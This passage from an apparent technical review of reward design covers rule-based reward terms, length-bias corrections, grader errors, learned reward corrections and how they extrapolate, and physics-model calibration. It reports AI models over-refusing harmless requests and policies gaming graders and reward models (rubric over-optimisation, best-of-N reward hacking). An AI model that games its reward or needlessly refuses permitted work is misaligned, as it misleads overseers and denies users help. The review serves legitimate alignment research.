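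Rules can also come from preference data. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) uses a reasoning model to explain why one answer was preferred in each of 256 comparisons, extract rules from the explanations and merge the duplicates. During training, a smaller language model checks each rule, and the share of rules satisfied, multiplied by 10, is added to the reward model's score. The resulting model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 21.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after adjustment for length, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline without rules. Two versions without the factor of 10 scored 14.5% and 16.5%, so the rules helped only when their term was large enough relative to the reward model's score.

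*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combines a reward model's score with checks of factual claims and of explicit instructions, such as a limit on length. In mathematics, a program called a verifier can often check the final answer. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers with a reward model on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check automatically. One widely used verifier accepted 38.6% of the correct answers and 1.6% of the wrong ones. With a low threshold for acceptance, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones.

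Blending the two scores directly made training unstable. Tao and colleagues instead used the verifier's result to set a range and the reward model's score to set the position within it. Answers that fail the check score between −α and α, and answers that pass score between 1 − β and 1 + β. If α and β are both 0.1, failed answers score at most 0.1 and passing answers at least 0.9, so the reward model can't lift a failed answer above a passing one. On hard-to-verify problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 when trained with the verifier alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

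Training algorithms of the kind used here usually divide each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. When every sampled answer fails the check, this division cancels α, so a small α doesn't keep the reward model's influence small. The policy then learns at full strength from a score that is often high for wrong answers. A designer can avoid this by skipping the division for such groups.

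### Correcting for length

Reward models have often favoured long answers, and many developers subtract a penalty for length. One of the baselines that Wang and Xiong tested subtracts

½ · (length / 300) − ½

from the reward, so an answer of 600 tokens loses half a point and one of 150 tokens gains a quarter. It raised the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval from 15.1% to 16.2%, but lowered the average on another test of dialogue, MT-Bench, from 7.68 to 7.29.

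Such a penalty is appropriate only if the reward model still scores longer answers too highly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five reward models using school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a longer version of the correct answer of about 477 words. An unbiased model should rank the two correct answers above the incorrect one equally often. An older model did so more often for the long version. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove that bias, had the opposite one and sometimes ranked a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. A length penalty would make those models worse on such problems.

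Fein and colleagues correct the bias inside the reward model. They take the model's internal activations for long and short versions of the same correct answers and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction p that represents length. They then remove the component along p from the activations h of every new answer:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

If the reward is a weighted sum u · h of these activations, as in most reward models, the change amounts to adding

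g = −(p · h)(u · p)

This is an additive correction with a single feature. Its sign follows from u · p, so it works on models that favour length and on models that penalise it. The researchers built the direction from synthetic answers. The correction reduced biases related to length, answer position and hedged language without noticeably lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It did not work well for sycophancy (agreeing with the user) or for a preference for the style of particular language models, which no single direction captures.

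Other recent systems correct for length outside the reward model:

- In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the penalty grows linearly with length and applies only to answers whose original score is positive. Anyone who copies this design should stop the penalty at zero. Otherwise an overlong answer with a score of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.8 ends at −0.3, below an equally long but worse answer that keeps its original −0.1.
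- *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares lengths only among answers to the same prompt, and the adjustments within each group add up to zero. A hard question that needs long answers is therefore not at a disadvantage. Only answers with high scores can earn an extra bonus for brevity. Most of the growth in length was in the model's reasoning, which the reward model never reads, so better preference labels for the final answers would not have prevented it.
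- Li and colleagues also tested their multiplier on chat. Ordinary training doubled the average answer of one model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the multiplier the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a test of chat quality still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one used for *Rufus-Air*, and found that each had a significant bias toward either longer or shorter answers. A few hundred pairs of short and long correct answers are enough to find out which way a model is biased before choosing a penalty.

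### Grader errors

A rule-based term works only as well as the grader, the program that applies the rules. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes and measured how often the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one.

| Grader | Accuracy on propositions | Wrong rankings, hard refusals | Wrong rankings, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
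| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The errors fall mainly on harmless requests. This fits the training results, in which weaker graders led to more needless refusals but hardly changed safety. Judging whether an answer is complete and correct is much harder than recognising an apology and a statement of inability. Even the large grader was only 82.9% accurate at judging whether an answer fully complied.

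Accuracy can also hide serious errors when a proposition is rarely true. On forbidden content, the extra small grader was right 7.4% of the time and the small one 92.5%. These figures add up to almost 100%, which suggests that one grader marked nearly every answer as containing forbidden content and the other marked almost none. The large grader was right 96.9% of the time, but if only about 7% of the answers contained forbidden content, it could still have missed two in five of them. Designers should measure misses and false alarms separately, on a set with many answers for which the proposition is true and many for which it is false.

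Graders are also inconsistent. When Wang and Xiong gave their grader the same question 100 times with random sampling, its less common reply came up about 17% of the time on average. Using the probability of "yes" instead of a single sampled reply removes this noise.

### Answers that satisfy the rules only in form

Training pushes the model toward answers that the grader accepts, including those accepted by mistake. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric's reward as a weighted sum of scores on its criteria, the same form as Mu and colleagues' rule term. Rubrics often replace the reward model instead of correcting it, but they depend on graders in the same way.

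Two graders assessed a model before and after rubric training. The model gained 17.7 points in coverage and lost 8.2 points on physicians' criteria when scored by the first grader, which belongs to the same model family as the grader used in training. When scored by the second, from a different family, it gained 5.5 points and lost 28.1. The model had learned to write answers that satisfied the first grader but not the second. The share of the physicians' criteria that the first grader judged met and the second judged unmet rose from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% after.

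One precaution is to have an unrelated model grade a sample of answers throughout training, and to stop when its grades begin to diverge from those of the grader used in training. Rules about results are also harder to satisfy superficially than rules about wording. A mathematical verifier checks the answer itself, whereas a rule requiring "a detailed explanation" may reward padding.

### Conflicts between terms

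Adding terms together allows a good score on one to compensate for a bad score on another. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains models to use tools safely, the reward is a judge's score from 0 to 3, plus up to 2 points for correct format, minus a length penalty of

max(0, (length − 400) / 400)

for each turn. A turn of 1,600 tokens loses 3 points, which is the entire range of the judge's score. A long, safe turn can therefore score no better than a short, unsafe one with the same format. Before training, a designer can find conflicts like this by writing down the largest change that each term can make and checking that minor terms can't outweigh major ones.

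The conflict between safety and helpfulness is harder to remove, because it also occurs when the reward is not a sum of separate terms. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a judge of refusals that was given the context of each request. Reinforcement learning increased refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and reduced compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later training stage reversed most of the drop in compliance and about half of the increase in refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) treats the model's reasoning and its final answer separately, so that the model can reason through a risky request before giving a safe answer. A small model trained this way had the best balance between safety and refusals among open models of similar size.

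OpenAI has changed its approach to refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training for GPT-5, which computes the reward by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A response with a safety score near 0 therefore gets almost no reward, however helpful it is.

They also changed what the safety score measures. Under the behaviour policy of Mu and colleagues, the type of request determines whether the model should answer or refuse, which works badly when the same information has both harmless and harmful uses. An earlier model, o3, fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks, but refused when slightly different wording made the purpose sound suspicious. The newer reward scores the answer instead of the request, and a refusal can still earn credit for helpfulness if it offers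 safe alternatives. In a controlled comparison, this made answers to ambiguous requests safer, while safety on clearly malicious requests stayed about the same. A developer who uses rules can borrow this idea without switching to a product of scores, by adding propositions about how much practical detail an answer gives.

### Requests that no rule covers

When two answers satisfy the same propositions, the rule term is the same for both, and only the reward model's score separates them. Any fault in the reward model that the rule writers didn't foresee therefore remains. For example, some annotators who worked with Mu and colleagues preferred answers to messages about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people elsewhere. A reward model would learn this preference from their ratings. The published rules prevent this because they include a proposition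 about providing resources, but somebody had to notice the problem before writing it.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) automates part of this search. At each training step, a language model compares the current policy's answers with those of a control policy and proposes criteria that the rubric lacks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use their reference policy in much the same way. The new criteria can still miss a fault that both policies share.

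*AMARIS* (2026) lets a language model create, delete, split and reweight rules during training in response to new behaviour. It keeps a fixed set of basic rules throughout to stop the policy from drifting too far. Without this set, the language model could delete rules that seem to hold back progress but prevent reward hacking.

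## What the correction predicts outside the labelled states

When no rule applies to an answer, the rule term is zero and the proxy's score is unchanged. A correction that a neural network has learned from preferences has no such definite default. It gives a number for every state, including states unlike any in the labelled data. The labels don't determine the correction in those unfamiliar states, so it depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

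### An example on a line

Suppose an agent chooses a position x between 0 and 10. The proxy reward is x. The true reward is x up to 6 and 12 − x beyond it, so the best position is 6. The exact correction is 0 up to 6 and 12 − 2x beyond it. The labels cover positions only up to 7, where the exact correction is −2. The table compares three corrections that fit the labels perfectly and differ only beyond 7.

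| Correction beyond 7 | Corrected reward at 10 | Agent's choice | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to zero | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Stays at −2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Keeps falling by 2 per unit | 2 | 6 | 6 |

With either of the first two corrections, the agent goes to 10, as it would have with the uncorrected proxy, so the labels have not changed its behaviour.

The continued trend succeeds here because the true correction happens to be a straight line beyond 6. If the proxy instead overrated every position beyond 7 by 2, the labels up to 7 would be the same, but the true reward at 10 would be 8. The trend would still keep the agent at 6 and lose 2 points, while the other two corrections would lead it to the best position. No way of fitting the labels can distinguish these cases, so the designer has to know something about the proxy's errors or collect a label beyond 7.

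### Returning to zero

A Gaussian process is a regression method that assumes similar corrections in nearby states and, in its usual form, expects zero where it has no data. A common measure of similarity between two states at distance d is

exp(−d² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ is a length scale that the designer chooses or fits. If the only label is a correction of −2 at position 7, and ℓ is 1, the prediction is −1.2 at 8, −0.3 at 9 and −0.02 at 10. The method also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which grows with distance from the labels.

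The normal distribution that Cao and colleagues centre on the proxy also makes the correction default to zero. In a state without labels, the only term left to minimise is the penalty g² / (2σ²), which is smallest at g = 0. A neural network acquires this default only if the designer computes the penalty in unlabelled states too, because a penalty averaged over the labelled segments doesn't directly restrain the correction elsewhere. The replay buffer contains plenty of unlabelled states, so extending the penalty to them requires only more computation.

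### Settling at a constant

Cao and colleagues replace the penalty with a tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs. Suppose the correction in the example has a tanh limit of 3, and the input to the tanh continues in a straight line beyond 7. The correction at 10 is then about −3, so the corrected reward is about 7 and the agent goes there. With a limit of 5, the correction is about −4.8 and the agent stays at 6. The labels require a limit of only 2, so a limit that fits every labelled error may still be too low elsewhere. If the line continued past 11, a limit of 5 would also fail, because the proxy has no upper bound.

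A network's predictions can also approach a constant without a saturating output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text networks on eight datasets with three loss functions. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the networks' predictions came to the best constant, which is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input.

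Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs fit poorly with the patterns in the network's weights, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the bias terms, which are the same for every input and tend to add up to roughly the best constant prediction.

When a correction is fitted to numerical scores by squared error, the best constant is the average correction over the labelled states. With labels spread evenly from 0 to 7, this average is −0.14, which is close to zero because the proxy is right on most of that range. Reverting to it is therefore almost the same as reverting to zero. If all the labels lay between 6 and 7, the average would be −1.

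Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the constant added to the correction, so no single constant is best for it to revert to. If the network has a linear output layer, the preference loss has zero gradient with respect to the final bias, so that bias stays at its initial value, usually zero, unless another term in the loss changes it.

### Continuing a trend

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that such networks become linear almost immediately outside the training data, along any direction away from the origin. Straight lines fitted to these predictions had an R² above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Xu and colleagues also proved that, for very wide two-layer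 networks trained with squared loss, the slope approaches a constant with an error proportional to 1/distance.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the slope equals the trend at the last label, because the slope depends on all the training data. The example still holds if the two differ somewhat, since any correction that falls by more than 0.67 per unit beyond 7 keeps the agent at 6.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the extrapolation is right when the true function is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant during training or when some inputs were always negative. If a robot's gripper stays at table height in every labelled clip, for example, the clips can't determine how the correction should change when the gripper rises.

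A good proxy can make the linear condition easier to meet. Xu and colleagues recommend building known non-linearities into a network's inputs or structure, so that the network only has to learn a linear part. A residual reward model does something similar when the proxy captures the complicated part of the reward. In Du and colleagues' example, the proxy is a wave and the true function is the wave plus a straight line, so a ReLU correction only has to extend the line. A network trained from scratch would also have to extend the wave, which it can't do.

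### Which behaviour to expect

The two studies tested different kinds of unfamiliar input, which may be why they appear to disagree. Xu and colleagues moved inputs further from the origin, which made their values larger. Kang and colleagues changed the content of images, such as by adding noise, rotating them or using a different artistic style. A robot that reaches further than in any labelled clip is closer to the first case, and a camera image of a new object is closer to the second. A ReLU network with a tanh output would probably continue a trend until its output reached the limit of the tanh function.

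There is little evidence from reward models. Kang and colleagues ran one experiment in which a network predicted rewards. An agent earned 1 for naming the object in an image correctly, lost 4 for naming it wrongly and got 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is −3.5. As the images became noisier, the predicted rewards for naming a class moved towards this average, so the agent declined more often. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, although it had the same option.

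That network learned from numerical rewards for single decisions. No published study appears to have measured how a correction learned from preferences behaves outside the labelled states. Models of weather, rivers and machines provide more direct tests of learned corrections.

Research on language models shows that reversion to a constant has important exceptions. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found, across 15 datasets and four language models, that answers exploiting a reward model were consistently far from ordinary ones in the reward model's internal representation. Training would not favour these answers if every unfamiliar answer received only an average reward. Kang and colleagues also found that reversion fails for adversarial inputs, which are constructed to fool the network. Policy training searches for high predicted reward, so it can find such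 inputs without anyone intending it.

### Why policy training finds the errors

A reward model can be accurate on its labelled data and still train a policy toward bad outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as a change of distribution. The labels cover one set of outputs, and the trained policy then produces others that were rare or absent in that set.

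The policy moves toward states that the corrected reward overrates. Suppose 100 unlabelled states all have a true reward of 0, and the corrected reward has independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 predictions is about 2.5 on average, and with 1,000 states it is about 3.2. In both cases, the policy would usually prefer a worthless state to a labelled state with a correctly predicted reward of 2. Underestimates do less damage because the policy avoids the states they affect.

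Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this effect without training a policy. A language model wrote N answers to each question, and a reward model selected one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Training against a rubric can have the same result. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% and then declined while the proxy kept rising to 72%.

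### New labels where the policy goes

If a state's reward is overestimated, the policy learns to visit it, which produces the behaviour that most needs a label. In the example, once the agent goes to 10, a labeller can find out that the true reward there is 2, and the correction at 10 then falls to −8. An underestimate is harder to discover. If the correction continues a trend and wrongly keeps the agent at 6, the agent never visits 10 and nobody labels it.

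Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied robot-style control tasks. They found that reward models trained on a fixed set of preferences reliably judged trajectories similar to those in the set but failed on new ones the policy discovered. Failures on trajectories close to the current policy's were the most harmful because they directly affected its next update.

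The method sends the agent into states near its current behaviour that the preference data cover poorly, then asks for preferences on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. The familiar ones help preserve accuracy where the reward model already works. The method used both preferences and training steps more efficiently than the baselines. This is good evidence that coverage near the policy matters, although the experiments learned complete rewards instead of corrections to a proxy.

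Hu, Li and colleagues had already found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that many labels go to behaviour the agent has abandoned. They ran PEBBLE on a task in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal. One version chose clips to label at random, and another chose the clips on which several reward networks disagreed most. Both often chose clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing only recent clips led to much better performance.

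On walking tasks, results got worse when Hu and colleagues then drew 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the whole replay buffer. Old clips from the buffer show what earlier policies did, whereas Zhu and colleagues, who recommend a mixture, deliberately explore behaviour that the current policy could soon adopt. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between the two findings. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling* also favours current behaviour, by selecting clips that are likely under the current policy.

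Cao and colleagues sample the clips they compare from the replay buffer, so a designer who uses their loop could try sampling only recent clips by changing a few lines of code. This restriction would be a mistake if the policy were already stuck in an exploit, as in the tomato gridworld, where recent clips contain no alternative to compare with.

Collecting new labels is the only remedy that reveals the true reward in unfamiliar states, but it requires people to be available throughout training. *PrefPI* (2026) adapts existing methods that depend on a reward model and refits that model on 50 newly labelled trajectories in every iteration. The agent also has to try the doubtful behaviour before anyone can judge it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a patient's insulin pump.

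### Ensembles and pessimism

A designer who can't label every new state can make the agent avoid uncertain ones. Pessimism means training on a low estimate of the reward instead of the most likely value. With several correction networks, one such estimate is

r₀ + mean(g) − λ · sd(g)

where the mean and standard deviation are taken across the networks and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three networks predict corrections of −1, −4 and −7 at position 10. Their mean is −4 and their standard deviation is 3, so with λ = 1 the pessimistic reward is 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. The agent stays at 6.

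An ensemble detects disagreement between its networks, which can be small even when they are all wrong. If the predictions are −1, −2 and −3, the standard deviation is 1, and λ has to exceed 2 to keep the agent at 6. If all three predictions return to zero, the standard deviation is 0 and no value of λ helps. Networks with the same structure, trained on the same labels, may well extrapolate in the same way. Training them on different subsets of the labels or giving them different structures should make them disagree more. A Gaussian process avoids this problem because its standard deviation grows with distance from the labelled states, even when its prediction returns to zero.

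Cao and colleagues already train three networks, so the penalty would add almost no computation. For a large language model, though, running three reward models takes about three times as much computation as running one. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that disagreement is also a poor guide to what people should label. *OPRIDE* (2026) likewise describes choosing comparisons by disagreement as inefficient for finding the best policy.

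Yu and colleagues add only one network, which they train to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its squared prediction error is small on familiar answers and larger on unusual ones, so they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward. The training uses the language model's own answers and needs no labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the additional network trained only on GSM8K problems.

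| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward minus unfamiliarity | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

Combining the two scores worked best on the familiar problems. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better, which suggests that its scores hurt the results there. A penalty of fixed strength can't fix that, so the designer has to notice that the reward model has stopped working and give it less weight. The prediction target also mattered. When the network learned to predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%.

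The penalty adds roughly as much computation as scoring each answer a second time. These experiments only tested selection among finished answers. A policy trained against the penalised reward could also learn to exploit errors in the penalty.

Pessimism can also use a set of possible rewards instead of a penalty. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025) treats training as a game between the policy and a reward model that must stay within a confidence set built from the preferences. In the line example, such a set would contain both possible true rewards. Position 10 is worth 2 under one and 8 under the other, while position 6 is worth 6 under both. Position 6 has the best worst case, but if the true reward at position 10 is 8, choosing position 6 earns 2 points less. Jia's algorithm therefore also collects new preferences as the policy changes, which can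 shrink the set.

### Limits on distance from a reference policy

Another way to keep a policy near its labels is to penalise it for departing from a reference policy. In language model training, the usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a single decision, the best policy under this penalty has

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a) / β)

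where π_ref is the reference policy and r the corrected reward. Suppose the reference policy chooses position 6 with probability 0.20 and position 10 with probability 0.01, and the correction stays at −2 beyond 7. The corrected rewards are 6 and 8. With β = 1, the new policy chooses 10 about 0.37 times as often as 6. With β = 0.5, it chooses 10 about 2.7 times as often. If the correction returned to zero instead, the same thing would happen at β = 1. The right strength for the penalty therefore depends on how much the corrected reward overrates unfamiliar states, which is exactly what the designer doesn't know.

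Some methods use firmer limits. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* attributes reward hacking to states and actions that the dataset doesn't support, and explicitly constrains the policy. Wang and Zhou prove that their conservative planning algorithm can compete with the best policy the data cover. In the line example, that policy goes to 6, even if the true reward at 10 is 8.

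Yu and colleagues object that distance limits penalise all unfamiliar answers, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their own penalty has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it measures unfamiliarity rather than error. A distance limit is still the simplest option when the designer has a good reference policy, because it needs no estimate of uncertainty.

### Inverse reward design

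The remedies so far treat all states far from the labels as doubtful, even though the designer may have tested the proxy in many of them. The proxy deserves more trust in the states where it was tested. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants, but only in the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt with a reward that favours dirt paths. The reward has no term for lava because the tests contained no lava. A second reward that also penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so the designer's choice of the first is not evidence that crossing lava is acceptable.

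The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work. If the true reward is r, the probability that a designer writes the proxy r₀ is

P(r₀ | r) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the expected true return of an agent that follows r₀ in the design environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then turns the proxy into a probability distribution over true rewards.

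Suppose the true reward on the line is equally likely to be x everywhere or to peak at 6, and that the designer could have written either as the proxy but wrote x. Let β be 1.

| Positions tested by the designer | P(writes x), true reward is x | P(writes x), true reward peaks at 6 | Probability that x is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 98% |

If the tests stopped at 6, both proxies would have sent the agent to 6, so the choice between them is no evidence of what the designer wanted. Position 10 then has an expected reward of 6, the average of 10 and 2. Position 6 has the same expected reward without the risk, so a risk-averse agent stays there. If the tests covered the whole line, a designer who wanted the peak would probably have noticed the agent going to 10.

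Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with risk-averse planning in small grid worlds. The agent avoided lava that the proxy did not account for, even when it had only raw sensor features and the designer had built no lava detector. In another test, two sensors had always agreed during design but later gave conflicting readings. An agent that treated the proxy as the true reward went to squares where the sensors disagreed, while the agent that used inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors detected.

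The main drawback is the amount of computation needed to apply the formula, because a program has to solve a planning problem for each of the other proxies the designer could have written to work out how well it would have performed. An approximation that needs less computation trains an agent on the proxy in the design environment and treats the agent's behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert. The designer also has to specify the design environment and a range of possible true rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not have the same form as the proxy. Risk-averse planning also avoids harmless novelties, such as a new kind of paving.

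*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several proxies. The designer writes a separate proxy for each environment without trying to make it work in the others, and the method infers a single true reward from all of them. This suits designers who find writing rewards easier than judging behaviour.

A residual reward model can use this idea without the full calculation. The designer can make the variance σ² in the Gaussian penalty small in situations where they tested the proxy and large elsewhere. Without labels, the most likely correction is still zero, but it is much less certain in the untested situations. A pessimistic agent then avoids those situations and still relies on the proxy in the tested ones.

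### When the proxy is a safe default

In the line example, falling back on the proxy is worse than learning from scratch. A reward learned from scratch falls from 6 to 5 between positions 6 and 7. Its maximum is at 6 whether it then returns to zero, stays at 5 or keeps falling, so the agent earns 6. A correction that returns to zero sends the agent to 10, where it earns 2. But if the proxy's error had stayed at 2 beyond 7, the agent would have earned 8 by falling back on the proxy and only 6 by learning from scratch. And if the labels had stopped at position 5, a reward learned from scratch that continued the upward trend would also have sent the agent to 10.

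The proxy is the safer default when its highest values lie in or near the labelled states. For example, in an unfamiliar state, the hand-written robot proxy of Cao and colleagues still rewards moving the hand to the object and the object to the goal, whereas a network trained from scratch might predict almost anything. The proxy is also a good default in unlabelled states where the designer has tested it thoroughly.

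A learned proxy is less dependable than one written as a formula because, like the correction, it has to extrapolate. For example, the proxy that Cao and colleagues learned from demonstrations gave the robot little guidance away from the demonstrated paths.

Falling back on the proxy is dangerous when its highest values lie outside the labelled states, or when it omits something that matters only there, such as lava. To check for the first problem, a designer can train a policy on the proxy alone and compare its highest proxy returns with the best corrected returns among the labelled episodes. In the line example, the highest proxy return is 10 and the best corrected return is 6, so a correction that falls to zero outside the labelled states would send the agent there.

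If the designer cannot collect new labels, they can choose a default correction below zero. On the line, any default below −4 would keep the agent at 6. The designer can train the network towards this value on unlabelled states outside the situations where the proxy has proved reliable. The experiment by Kang and colleagues used the same principle, and its agent became cautious because guessing earned less reward on average than declining.

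## How physics models with learned corrections extrapolate

Scientists were correcting imperfect models long before anyone tried to correct a reward. They start with a simulator of a river, a molecule or the atmosphere, estimate its error from scarce measurements, and then use the corrected simulator in conditions they haven't measured. The simulator corresponds to the proxy reward and the measurements to the labels. Their experience is useful because they can often check the corrected simulator's predictions afterwards, by measuring a flood or seeing where a thrown object lands.

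### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

The standard formulation comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. They write a measurement z, taken in conditions x, as

z = ρ · η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η is the simulator's output, θ stands for its unknown constants, ρ is a scale factor, and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy δ is the error that remains even with the best values of θ. Kennedy and O'Hagan model it as a Gaussian process and learn it from the measurements. One of their examples uses data from a radiation release at Tomsk. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity*, describes their framework as canonical.

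Apart from θ, this is the scaled additive form b·r₀ + g, and it has the same ambiguity. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, points out that for any value of θ, some discrepancy makes the fit perfect. Unlimited measurements over a range of conditions would determine the sum of the scaled model and the discrepancy within that range, but not how much each contributes.

How the reward is divided between the scaled proxy, b·r₀, and the learned correction matters outside the range of the labelled states, because the two parts extrapolate differently. Suppose that b = 1 with one correction and b = 0.5 with another give identical rewards in every labelled state. If both corrections return to zero elsewhere, the first corrected reward becomes r₀ and the second becomes half of r₀, and we can't tell from the labels which is right.

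### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied the problem with an example small enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes that work is proportional to effort:

η(x, β) = βx

The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

true work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The constant β represents the machine's efficiency at very low effort, and its true value is 0.65. With this value, the simulator predicts 2.6 units of work at an effort of 4, but the machine does only 2.17. At an effort of 6, it predicts 3.9, but the machine does only 3.0.

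O'Hagan's slides give the efficiency that one would estimate by fitting the simulator without any correction. The numbers after ± are standard deviations.

| Efforts measured | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

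All the estimates are too low, and more data only reduce their stated uncertainty. With 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the fitted simulator predicts 3.43 ± 0.07 units of work at an effort of 6, which is six standard deviations from the true value.

Another of O'Hagan's examples is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. When the simulator is fitted to 91 measurements from the first unit of time, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6 at time 5.0. The real peak is 12.2, at time 2.2. When the 91 measurements run up to time 4 and so include the peak, the estimated peak temperature is 11.85 ± 0.08, which is close enough for many purposes, although the stated uncertainty is still far too small.

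Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a zero-mean Gaussian process to correct the model of the simple machine. At an effort of 1.5, which was inside the measured range, the predictions were right and improved with more data. At an effort of 6, more data didn't help because all of it came from efforts below 4. The uncertainty at 6 was wide enough to cover the true value, but the predictions got worse at higher efforts.

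The estimated efficiency also remained too low. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, list it as 0.535 with 31 measurements and 0.533 with 61, against a true value of 0.65. The estimate is low because the prior favours small corrections on both sides of zero. An efficiency of 0.65 requires a correction that falls steadily to −0.43 at an effort of 4, whereas an efficiency of 0.565 requires one that never exceeds 0.1 in either direction.

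Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan improved their estimate of efficiency by using knowledge about friction. They required the correction to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimate rose to about 0.64.

These facts improve the estimate of β, but they only cover efforts up to 1.5, so they don't determine the correction at an effort of 6. If the correction had returned to zero by then, the better estimate of β would make the prediction worse. It would give 0.64 × 6 = 3.84, while the original estimate would give 0.535 × 6 = 3.21, and the true value is 3.0. O'Hagan concludes that extrapolation also needs good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the measured range, and calls this "seriously challenging".

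### Stating how the error grows

One way to supply such knowledge is to assume a rate at which the simulator gets worse. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025) does this for a simulator that is exactly right at x = 0 and less reliable further out. The covariance between the corrections at x and x′ is

c² (x x′)^r exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The standard deviation of the correction at x is then c·x^r, which grows with x. The data determine r and the other constants.

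The simple machine shows how much the predictions depend on r. Suppose we know that the efficiency is 0.65 and have measured the correction only once, at an effort of 4, where it is exactly −0.43. With a length scale ℓ of 4, the predictions at an effort of 6 are as follows.

| Power r | Predicted correction at 6 | Predicted work at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | −0.38 | 3.52 |
| 1 | −0.57 | 3.33 |
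| 2 | −0.86 | 3.04 |
| 3 | −1.29 | 2.61 |
| True values | −0.90 | 3.00 |

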